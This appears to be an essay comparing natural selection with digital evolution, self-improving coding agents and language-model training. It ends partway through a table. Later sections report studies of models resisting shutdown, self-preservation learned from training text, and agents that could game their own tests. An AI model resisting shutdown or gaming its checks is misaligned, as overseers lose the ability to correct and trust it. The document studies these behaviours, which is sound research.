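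Lenski and colleagues also wrote a program that performs EQU in 19 instructions, though it cannot copy itself. They needed no useful intermediate stages because they knew what they wanted and what each instruction would do. The evolving populations used the same instructions without foresight, and they never reached EQU unless simpler functions brought rewards on the way. Although they ran on a computer, these populations evolved by the same tinkering that Jacob described in living things.

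Some readers might object that the experimenters biased the result by rewarding simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, since complex features are supposed to build on simpler ones that were already useful. This is a fair reply, but it means that the experiment shows what selection can do when such a series of steps exists, not how often one exists for abilities that matter outside Avida.

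### High scores for the wrong thing

The rewards in Avida produced the function the experimenters wanted, but this does not always happen. Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them, and classed some as cases of misspecified fitness functions, in which the variants scored well on the formula without doing what the experimenter had meant it to measure. In one case, simulated creatures bred for fast movement grew tall and simply fell over.

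A fitness function is a proxy for what its author wants, and selection keeps whatever raises the score, even when the result isn't what the author wanted. Ray set no particular goal for Tierra, so it could not fail in this way, but he also had no grounds to expect anything useful from it.

### How many errors selection can tolerate

Selection needs some copying errors, but too many destroy what it has built. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit, known as the error threshold, in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have kept their information.

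Let *L* be the number of instructions in a program and *μ* the chance of an error in copying each one. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *μ*) multiplied by itself *L* times, which is close to *e* to the power −*μL*. Suppose the program makes *σ* copies in the time its mutants take to make one. It can hold its place only if its perfect copies alone outnumber that one, so *σ* times *e* to the power −*μL* must be greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the longest program that selection can maintain:

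*L* ≈ ln *σ* / *μ*

With a tenfold advantage and one error per 1,000 instructions, *L* is 2.3/0.001, or about 2,300. A hundredfold advantage would only double this to 4,600, but reducing the error rate to one in 10,000 would raise it to 23,000. The possible length of a program therefore depends far more on copying accuracy than on reproductive advantage. The formula assumes that every error does harm, so instructions that can change without effect do not count towards *L*.

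EQU was well within this limit. With a 32-fold advantage and Avida's rate of 0.0025 errors per instruction, selection could maintain about 1,400 essential instructions, and EQU depended on 35.

Some of Ray's populations probably crossed the threshold. In two long runs, the programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the error rate stayed the same, and both communities soon died out. Ray suggested that the genomes had "melted". At one error per 1,000 instructions, only about a quarter of the copies of a 1,400-instruction program would be perfect, so the program would have to reproduce four times as fast as its mutants to survive.

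In later experiments, he varied the mutation rate. Communities often died when mutations affected half or more of the programs in each generation. The programs improved fastest when mutations affected about a quarter of them, and more slowly at every lower rate.

### Copying a modern model

A large AI model is at the other extreme. Suppose it has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, and a computer miscopies one bit in every 10¹⁵. Both figures are assumptions, chosen for illustration. The expected number of errors in a copy is

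10¹² × 16 × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.016

About one copy in 63 would therefore contain a flipped bit. With a tenfold advantage, the error threshold would be 2.3 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than 140 times the size of the model.

A higher error rate would make little difference. If it were a thousand times higher, each copy would have 16 flipped bits out of 16 trillion, and most of them would probably not noticeably change what the model does. Software can also detect such errors by calculating a short number, called a checksum, from the original file and another from the copy. If the two numbers differ, the software can discard the copy and make another.

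Random copying errors would thus produce almost no variation for selection to act on. Variation would have to come from retraining a model, editing it, or combining parts of several models. These changes can be large, and people usually make them for a purpose. The changes still count as variation for natural selection, because Lewontin's conditions do not require variation to be random. A copy of a retrained model inherits everything the retraining changed.

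### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes also almost always break ordinary machine code, which Ray describes as brittle. He reduced the problem by inventing a language for Tierra with only 32 instructions, in which programs find pieces of code by matching patterns rather than giving exact addresses. Researchers can now ask a large language model to make the changes instead of making them at random.

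*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Core War, a 1984 game in which players write programs, called warriors, that share a small simulated memory and try to make one another crash. The experiment is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use her as an image of species that must keep adapting because their rivals do.

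In each round, the system repeatedly picks a stored warrior and prompts GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to improve it. The new version fights, and scores higher the longer it survives and the fewer rivals survive with it. The system sorts warriors by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keeps the best of each kind. This sorting preserves variety, and the search did worse without it. The winner of the round joins the list of opponents, and the next warrior has to beat all of them.

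Without selection, warriors written by the language model beat an average of 1.7 per cent of 294 human-written ones. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate warrior against each human-written opponent, with 1,000 attempts at improvement for each. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96 per cent of the human-written ones, but individually they managed only 28 per cent on average. Each had been selected for defeating one particular opponent and had gained little general ability at the game.

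The growing list of opponents worked better. Over successive rounds, the warriors beat or tied with a rising share of human-written programs they had not faced before, and one warrior beat or tied with 85 per cent of them. Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were 77 per cent less common when warriors faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest.

In 96 independent runs, the warriors' results against various opponents also became more alike, while their code remained as diverse as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this with the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The effect was weak: it did not appear in every run, and they could detect it only by pooling many runs. Part of the similarity may have arisen because the same language model revised every warrior.

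The experiment is closer to horse breeding than to Tierra, because Kumar and colleagues chose the score, their software selected which warriors to keep, and a warrior did not have to copy itself to have descendants. The new feature is that a language model proposes the changes. Because the model has learned from code that people wrote, its changes are more likely than random ones to leave a working program. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such knowledge can speed up a search by orders of magnitude.

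They also found that a simple statistical model, given only the warriors' code, could account for 46 per cent of the variation in how well the warriors did against human-written ones. A system that used such predictions might reject some bad variants without running them.

Kumar and colleagues mention two other recent experiments that use language models in similar ways. In Foundation Model Self-Play (2025), models write competing strategies for games such as pursuit and evasion. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, has improved schedules, chip designs and methods of multiplying matrices. In such systems, people use selection as an engineering tool and choose its goal.

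### Outside the closed worlds

Ray kept his programs in a simulated computer partly for safety. He feared that programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Tierra's programs are only data to the real computer that runs it, no more dangerous than a text file, and Core War provides the same protection. Neither system can therefore show whether a self-copying program would survive on the internet.

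A program that copied itself and mutated on real computers would lack much of what closed worlds like Tierra provide. Tierra gives every new copy its own processor, and nobody searches the memory for a particular program to delete. Real computers have owners who can do that, and who pay for the electricity. Ray concluded from his results with Tierra that it was "rather easy to create life", but he had designed both its language and its computer to make evolution possible. A language model could help a program on real computers produce working variants, but the program would then depend on access to a model far larger than itself.

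Kumar and colleagues expect deployed language models to develop Red Queen dynamics as they interact. This is plausible where people keep revising their systems in response to one another, as attackers and defenders of computer networks already do, but such dynamics would not show that the systems were evolving on their own.

Experiments in closed digital worlds such as Tierra and Avida give little reason to expect that selection among self-copying programs would favour intelligence. Tierra's first parasites succeeded after losing almost half of their ancestor's code, and programs in Avida evolved a difficult function only when the experimenters rewarded both the function and the steps towards it. Outside these worlds, intelligence would spread among programs, as it does among animals, only as far as it helped them reproduce.

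These experiments also do not show how fast larger systems would evolve. Avida got through its 16,000 generations quickly because its programs were tiny. If a company retrained a large model every month and each version counted as a generation, it would need more than 1,300 years to complete as many. However, one round of retraining can change a model far more than a copying error changes a program.

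## Robots that design their own offspring

Mutations in Tierra and Avida were random. A robot that understood its own design could work out what a change would do before building it into its offspring. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum imagines a planet full of such robots in *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, a Nautilus extract from his 2021 book on alien life.

### From crabs to gazelles

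Kershenbaum begins with *Crabs on the Island*, a story by the Soviet physicist Anatoly Dneprov, which a science fiction magazine printed in English in 1968. An engineer named Cookling lands ten crates on a deserted tropical island and releases a robot crab that builds copies of itself. Larque Press (2018) describes this as a Darwinian experiment with military potential. In Kershenbaum's retelling, the copies begin to vary, and large crabs take small ones apart to build even larger crabs.

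Nobody plans the variants, so Dneprov's crabs evolve much as Tierra's programs did. Kershenbaum then imagines aliens seeding an empty planet with robots that have the foresight natural selection lacks. The robot gazelles know that longer legs would help them escape, so they give their descendants longer legs, while the robot lions reprogram themselves to stalk more quietly. He wonders whether the gazelles would soon be building spaceships and the lions designing weapons.

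### What foresight removes

In nature, lions eat generation after generation of gazelles before one happens to be born with longer legs, but a robot parent with foresight would not need to build the slow offspring. It could also leave out useless inherited parts, and Kershenbaum expects each robot to fit its way of life without anything like our wisdom teeth or appendix.

How much waste the robots avoid depends on how well they can predict future conditions. On Daphne Major, a robot finch that gave its young larger beaks after the drought would have been no better prepared for the later rain, unless it could forecast the weather six years ahead. Kershenbaum acknowledges that where conditions change quickly, creatures that pass on what they learned in life may have little advantage over those that evolve by natural selection, at least until they can communicate and plan together.

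Other robots are harder to predict than the weather because they make predictions too. Suppose a gazelle must dodge left or right, and a lion catches it by choosing the same side. The two animals cannot both predict each other correctly, no matter how intelligent they become. The gazelle's safest plan is to choose at random, which lets it escape half the time however intelligent the lion is.

Kershenbaum also expects foresight to remove signals that take a lot of resources to produce. Following a suggestion of Bostrom's, he argues that antlers, peacock feathers and birdsong are inefficient ways to say "I'm here and I'm strong", and that robots could send an email. But a weak robot can send that email as easily as a strong one, so its rivals would have no reason to believe it. Kershenbaum replies that a well-designed system would include checks on honesty. Someone would then have to run the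 checks, and robots with conflicting interests would have to trust whoever did, which foresight alone does not ensure.

### What remains

Kershenbaum thinks some limits would remain on the robot planet. Resources would still run out, and the robots would still vary and face tradeoffs, exploitation and death, though only some of these limits come from physics.

Scarcity still constrains robots that design their own offspring. If a one-kilogram robot crab and all its descendants doubled in number every day, they would outweigh the Earth on the 83rd day. Leaving the planet would not let them double forever, because the volume of space they could reach grows at most with the cube of time. How severe the scarcity becomes depends on whether the crabs' owner has rivals. A single owner could stop at a thousand crabs and keep them all well supplied, but an owner with rivals who stopped there would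 leave more metal for the rivals.

Kershenbaum takes some comfort from the fact that we see no sign in the night sky of robots spreading without limit. This is weak evidence that anything would restrain them, since there may be nobody close enough for us to observe who has built any.

Occasional copying errors are physically inevitable, but checking can make them too rare to matter, as it does for AI models. Kershenbaum's better point is that robots would vary their offspring deliberately. A parent might build one probe for swimming and another for flying, and the swimmer might then build separate models for deep and shallow water. He suggests that natural selection might not operate in such a community.

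Selection can still act on variation even when it is planned. Imagine two lineages of equally skilful robots. One uses all its resources to produce offspring, while the other spends a tenth of its resources on music and so leaves only 90 per cent as many. If the lineages start out equal in number and both pass on their tastes, the unmusical one will outnumber the musical one by about 38,000 to one after 100 generations. Selection will have changed what the robots on the planet want, even though every robot got exactly the offspring it intended. Preventing this would require controlling how many offspring each lineage leaves or stopping parents from passing on their goals.

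Tradeoffs are ultimately physical. A longer leg made of the same material is heavier or breaks more easily, whoever designs it. But gazelles need fast legs only because lions hunt them. A single designer of both animals could power them with solar panels, so the lions would not need to hunt.

Kershenbaum thinks the robots are unlikely to design themselves to live forever. Machines need not age as animals do, but accidents will still destroy them. A robot with a 1 per cent risk of being destroyed each year would last a century on average. If it kept three copies of itself at separate sites and replaced any losses annually, the chance of losing all three in one year would be one in a million, as long as the accidents were unrelated. However, an enemy could destroy all three on purpose. Robots that kept old models running would also be at a disadvantage against rivals that used the parts to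 build better ones. Some risk of death is therefore physically unavoidable, but competition could cause most of the deaths.

### The price of fighting

Exploitation arises only because other agents are present. The hawk-dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology, shows how it can harm them. Two robots find a battery worth 4 points, and each must decide whether to fight for it or share. If both share, they get 2 each. If one fights and the other shares, the fighter takes all 4. If both fight, one wins the battery and the other suffers damage worth 10 points, so with even odds each scores (4 − 10)/2, or −3, on average.

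Let *p* be the fraction of robots that fight. Their average payoffs are:

- for a fighter, −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p*
- for a sharer, 0*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 0.4. Below that level fighting scores higher and becomes more common, and above it sharing does. With 40 per cent fighting, every robot averages 1.2 points, although they would all average 2 if none fought. The difference comes from the 16 per cent of meetings in which both robots fight, each of which leaves the pair 10 points worse off.

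The robots could all do this calculation and still suffer the loss. Every robot can see that, when surrounded by sharers, it would get 4 points by fighting instead of 2. Fights arise because each robot chooses the move that earns it the most points, and greater intelligence makes it better at finding that move.

Clever robots might agree on a convention, for example that whoever reaches the battery first will fight for it and the latecomer will give way, so nobody gets hurt. If each robot arrives first half the time, the average payoff returns to 2. A latecomer has no reason to break the rule, since fighting would bring it −3 instead of 0. But the robots must agree about who arrived first, and the convention works only while the damage from a fight outweighs the value of the battery.

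Suppose the battery is worth 12. Against a fighter, a robot now gets 1 point on average from fighting and nothing from giving way. Against a sharer, it gets 12 from fighting and 6 from sharing. Fighting is better in both cases, so the robots all fight and average 1 point each, when they could have had 6 by sharing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### Programs that read each other

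Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a way for players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player gives a shared computer a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses its own player's action. He built on the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

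For the battery, each robot would submit a program that shares if the other program is identical to it and fights otherwise. When both robots submit this program, they share and each gets 6 points. If one robot submits anything else, the other fights, and the robot that switched can expect at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

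He also proves that, in any game, suitable programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its "threat point", the most it could still get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. With a battery worth 4, the threat point is 0, because a robot whose opponent is sure to fight can give way. An even split meets this condition, but so does one robot always taking the whole battery. Readable programs can therefore make a fair bargain stable, but they don't ensure that the robots will choose it. Two programs that always fight over the battery worth 12 are also an equilibrium.

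The method has demanding conditions: the robots must agree on a programming language, their programs must always finish running, and each robot must do what its program decides. The test for identical files is also fragile, since one extra space in either file would start a fight. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does. Two opponents that behave alike then get the same treatment, even if the text of their programs differs.

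Simulation can go on without end if each program simulates the other. One solution is for each program to share unconditionally one time in ten, at random, and otherwise to simulate its opponent and copy what it does. The chain of simulations then ends after ten programs on average. Readable code may also omit facts that affect the bargain, such as each robot's strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the theory to players with private information by letting their programs disclose it only under certain conditions.

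A robot must also know that the program it reads is the one its rival will run, and that it has understood that program correctly. Assadi gives a discouraging example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, from a 2015 contest to write harmless-looking code with a hidden malicious function. The programs were supposed to check that a country was dismantling its nuclear warheads, but the winning one could be made to accept an object containing very little fissile material as a genuine warhead.

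Assadi also doubts that future AI systems will easily understand each other's code. If they resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their code hardly better than we understand our brains. Two copies of one network could still use Tennenholtz's original test, since comparing files doesn't require understanding them. Robots from different lineages may have the most to fight about, but that test wouldn't help them.

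### A single decision-maker

The robots would not need to trust each other's programs if something more powerful than any of them could punish fighting. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone accepted and enforced could qualify. A singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

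With the battery worth 4 points, a singleton could fine each robot 3 points for fighting. A lone fighter would then keep 1 point instead of the 2 it could get by sharing, so no robot would fight and none would be fined. The singleton would have to notice the fights, and if it caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed 4 points. Bostrom mentions that a singleton could do something similar on a larger scale by deliberately changing which traits lead to more offspring. It could do this for the musical robots by limiting every lineage to the same number of descendants.

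A singleton must have no independent rivals within reach. Bostrom would not count even a government of the whole Earth as one if there were independent space colonies nearby. Distance also makes control harder. A radio signal can reach the far side of an Earth-sized planet in less than a tenth of a second, but a colony around another star would have to act for years before an order arrived, so it would need to share the singleton's goals and keep them.

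Removing rivals also removes a safeguard against bad government. Bostrom points out that a badly run state may lose people to its neighbours, copy their reforms or fall behind them, and that none of this can happen under a bad singleton. Surveillance and mind control might make such a regime permanent. A community of robots could therefore be worse off under a singleton, even if it no longer suffered losses from competition.

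### A future nobody chose

Assadi asks whether competition could decide humanity's future the way it decided which robots inherited the planet. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He offers the spread of farming as a plausible precedent. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, and no one chose farming for humanity as a whole.

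According to Assadi, three conditions could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, and a lasting advantage for defence over attack. With a strong enough defence, the musical robots could keep their territory and their music however numerous the others became. Similarly, people on remote islands kept hunting and gathering until farmers had ships that could reach them.

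If competition would prevail whenever all three conditions failed, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that they all fail. Someone might put the chance of having no world government at 60 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 70 per cent, and the chance of no defensive advantage if both are absent at 50 per cent. The result would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 per cent, if humanity avoids extinction. The numbers are only illustrative, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate. He argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

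Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, because human societies have grown from bands into states and international bodies. Assadi acknowledges this trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. We cannot tell from history which of them is right, because no earlier society had the technology to govern the whole planet.

The assumption that competition would otherwise prevail may be wrong. Assadi himself notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which apparently hurts their economies, yet they have not lost out to countries that don't. He suggests that technology now changes too fast for competition to eliminate such practices, but that progress may eventually slow down. The same could happen on the robot planet. While the robots keep finding large improvements, a clever lineage with tastes that use up a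 lot of resources might stay ahead. Once every lineage has the best available design, selection can act only on differences in what the robots want.

### A coding agent that edits itself

Engineers have already built a program that somewhat resembles Kershenbaum's robots. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write and change software) that can change its own code. Part of the name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

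They began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own test performance, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and the more promising agents go on to attempt more.
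4. The agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent had gained more precise editing tools and now attempted a task several times and chose the best result. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The smaller gain suggests that the search partly selected agents that happened to suit the tasks it used.

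Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Foresight alone achieved little. In the version without an archive, a language model still planned every change, but the SWE-bench score rose by only 3 points, because a change was kept whether or not it raised the score, as long as the agent could still edit code. Always choosing the highest-scoring agent to modify worked better but missed improvements that came through lower-scoring agents. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, much as the lineage that evolved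 EQU in Avida included a harmful mutation.

Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents also become better at making changes, contributed less than the name implies. When the unimproved starting agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, rather than 30. The 11-point difference is substantial, but it does not show that self-improvement accelerated.

The language model's plans were also unreliable. Only 51 per cent of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every change. The 51 per cent rate is remarkable compared with random mutation, but low for deliberate engineering. The system therefore uses foresight to produce variation and relies on selection to determine which variants have more offspring.

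The evidence that the improvements were general is mixed. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the best evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the model in the agent evolved on Polyglot, its advantage over the starting agent shrank to little more than one percentage point.

The machine also controlled much less than Kershenbaum's robots would. It could not retrain its underlying language model, and people chose its tests and set the rules for picking parents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The agents had no rivals to outwit and worked in isolation from other computers, so the experiment provides no evidence about hawks and doves.

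Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. This brings it closer to natural selection, though people still define good performance. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to make changes. If such a system could rewrite its tests too, selection would favour agents that made the tests easier, and a rising score would no longer show that the agents were improving at anything else.

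## Large language models

The coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own tools, but it could not retrain the language model that planned the changes. Nearly all of today's most capable AI systems are built around a large language model, so these models are the obvious place to look for an advanced mind that natural selection did not shape. However, engineers design the training process rather than the whole model, which acquires most of its knowledge and behavior during training, largely from text that people wrote.

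### What engineers specify and what training finds

Engineers make three main choices before training: the architecture, the data and the objective. The architecture is the network's layout, including the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that control its output) and how they connect. Most language models use the transformer, a 2017 design that lets each position in a text draw on information from earlier positions. The data usually consist of trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. The objective is a formula that scores the model's output.

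The parameters start as random numbers. In the first stage of training, the model processes a text and gives every possible next token a probability. Its penalty, called the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually comes next. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat", a model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, while one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

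The model learns the rules of grammar and the facts of geography without anyone writing them in, because they help it predict text. It stores them across billions of parameters in a form that its makers can only partly interpret.

After this stage the model continues texts, which is not always helpful. If someone types a quiz question, it may respond with five more quiz questions. In the second stage, instruction training, engineers train it on many examples of requests followed by good answers. The objective is still to predict the next token, so the model learns to imitate whoever wrote the answers. People wrote many of these answers, and other language models wrote many of the rest.

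In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For programming tasks, the score can come from running the code and checking the result. For tasks with no such check, people compare answers and say which is better. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain that this method is appealing because judging a performance is often easier than giving one. They mention a program that learned to do a backflip after people judged, about a thousand times, which of two attempts looked more like one. Engineers usually train a second network to predict such judgements, because people cannot score millions of answers.

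In all three stages, engineers set the standard and training produces a model that meets it, though perhaps not in the way they intended. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer confident ones, the model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

### Training compared with natural selection

The first stage of training has little in common with natural selection. The training program adjusts a single network rather than keeping the best of many variants in a population. It calculates which small changes will help before it makes them, which is a kind of foresight, though it extends only to the next small change. Like selection, the program can only modify what is already there.

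Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give many different answers to the same problem, and these answers are the variation. Training then changes the parameters to make answers like the successful ones more likely. But the answers do not reproduce, and only the single network that produced them all passes from one step to the next. Lewontin's second and third conditions therefore hold only if we loosely count a behaviour's growing share of the model's output as reproduction.

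The most important difference from natural selection is that a company decides what earns a high score in training, much as a breeder decides which horses to keep. Animals that ignored danger left fewer descendants, but a bad answer in training leads only to a small adjustment of the model's parameters. A model that answers well loses nothing by being indifferent to shutdown, so the scoring does not directly favor a fear of death. Companies also select on a larger scale, however, when they drop one model and develop another.

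### How fast a rewarded behaviour spreads

A simple formula describes what reinforcement learning does to a model's behaviour. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of behaviour *i*, *r*ᵢ its score, and *η* the step size, which determines how strongly each round of training acts. Each step multiplies the probability by exp(*ηr*ᵢ) and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(*ηr*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ exp(*ηr*ⱼ)

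Suppose a model checks its work in 1 per cent of its answers, and checking raises the score enough to increase *ηr* by 0.1. The odds of checking start at 1 to 99 and are multiplied by exp(0.1), or about 1.105, at each step. After 50 steps they have been multiplied by exp(5), or about 148, so the odds are 148 to 99 and the model checks about 60 per cent of its answers. After another 50 steps it checks more than 99 per cent.

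The odds of carrying a helpful mutation grow in the same way, but 50 human generations take about 1,250 years and 50 training steps might take a day.

The formula raises the probability of every high-scoring behaviour, including those the model has never produced, whereas real training can reward only answers the model gives. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a billion, a run that samples ten million answers has only a 1 per cent chance of producing it. The text-prediction stage is therefore important, because it determines which behaviours are common enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

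The formula also treats behaviours as separate, but in a real network they share parameters. Rewarding persistence on programming tasks might therefore make the model more persistent everywhere, including when someone asks it to stop. Scores are also noisy, and engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. If that penalty lets the odds grow at most 7.4-fold, a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent cannot rise above about 7 per cent.

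### Fears and values in the training text

Natural selection can influence a language model indirectly, through the people who wrote most of its training text. Selection shaped those people's fears, loyalties and ambitions, and a model has to capture something of how fear affects people to predict what a frightened character will say next. A model can acquire a fear of death this way even if training doesn't reward one.

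The text also contains what people have imagined about machines. Zador and LeCun complained that we expect intelligent machines to want power because we are primates, and decades of fiction and argument based on that expectation are now training data. A model can learn from this material that AI characters often fight back when someone threatens to switch them off.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that training text can make language models show self-preservation. The experimenters trained models on answers that defended their continued operation, for example by saying that shutdown would lose unfinished work. They then tested the models in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and a separate model scored each conversation for self-preservation. Models trained on the fullest versions of these answers showed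 the most. The training text was far more concentrated than an ordinary web page, so the experiment shows that imitation can generalise but doesn't measure how much self-preservation ordinary text produces.

A model that has learned to write a frightened character's lines will not necessarily act like that character. Human writing also includes soldiers who sacrifice themselves and patients who accept death calmly, and later training affects which characters the model tends to resemble.

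Dale and Saad discuss values that builders deliberately give AI systems. Proposals for aligning AI, meaning getting it to act on appropriate values, usually aim to match human preferences. But natural selection influenced those preferences, and it favours values that help people reproduce, whether or not they are correct. Philosophers call arguments based on this fact evolutionary debunking arguments.

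In Dale and Saad's example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species does grow there), but you have lost your reason for holding it. Similarly, if selection gave people a preference for their own group because it helped their ancestors compete, they may have no good reason for that preference. A model that learns from human examples or ratings could still acquire it. Dale and Saad suggest that people might also be biased against digital minds for similar reasons.

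These debunking arguments are very controversial, as Dale and Saad acknowledge. One objection is that they would also undermine science, since evolution influenced the abilities we use to do it. Whether or not our values are justified, evolution helped form them, and training passes many of them on to language models. Removing them isn't obviously safer. Dale and Saad warn that a powerful AI system might encounter a debunking argument and abandon values that had kept it safe, so they would rather it changed its values too little than too much.

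### Stopping a model in the middle of a task

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether models act to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a test by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. Thirteen leading models had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each new one with a command. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

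Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user told the models in advance to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2 per cent. However, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Grok 4 still resisted about 90 per cent of the time under a strengthened instruction. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Palisade varied both the wording and the placement of the instruction.

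Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about what their users wanted. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything except immediate acceptance of the shutdown as a failure, which was a stricter standard than Palisade's. The model complied 7 per cent of the time with no advance warning and 84 per cent when the user had told it to allow shutdown. When they made clear that this instruction took priority over the maths, it complied every time.

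They then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should provoke any desire to survive. It still complied in all 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance under these conditions is probably below 0.3 per cent. The same instructions worked in 500 runs each with o3 and a related model, o4-mini. In another control, the shutdown request came only after the maths was finished, and all three models complied every time, even with the original, less clear instructions.

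Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to do what the user had asked and could not tell which request mattered more. Gemini's written reasoning supports this conclusion. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge, and this rose to 89 per cent of failures in the version with an advance warning. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival might remain, and that resistance could return in a modified test.

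A reader objected beneath their post that this explanation is not really an alternative to instrumental convergence. In the reader's view, a model that resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its maths is reasoning exactly as the theory predicts, and clear instructions merely outweigh that reasoning. The reply was that a goal from the user's instructions is much less worrying than one the model carries between conversations, because the user can add a rule that shutdown comes first. The reader thought that a model which worked out the value of survival afresh in every conversation would be about as dangerous. The two sides largely agree about what happened in the test and disagree mostly about whether such rules will keep working in more capable models.

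### Resistance in newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in a wider range of situations. They took recordings of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks, cut each one off, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. They used 50 recordings from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials across the seven models. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator.

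Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent in recordings of real software developers. In an earlier version of the experiment, without the signature check, the rates were mostly much higher. Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files that the model had to read, where a genuine operator would not put them and the right response was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

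| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
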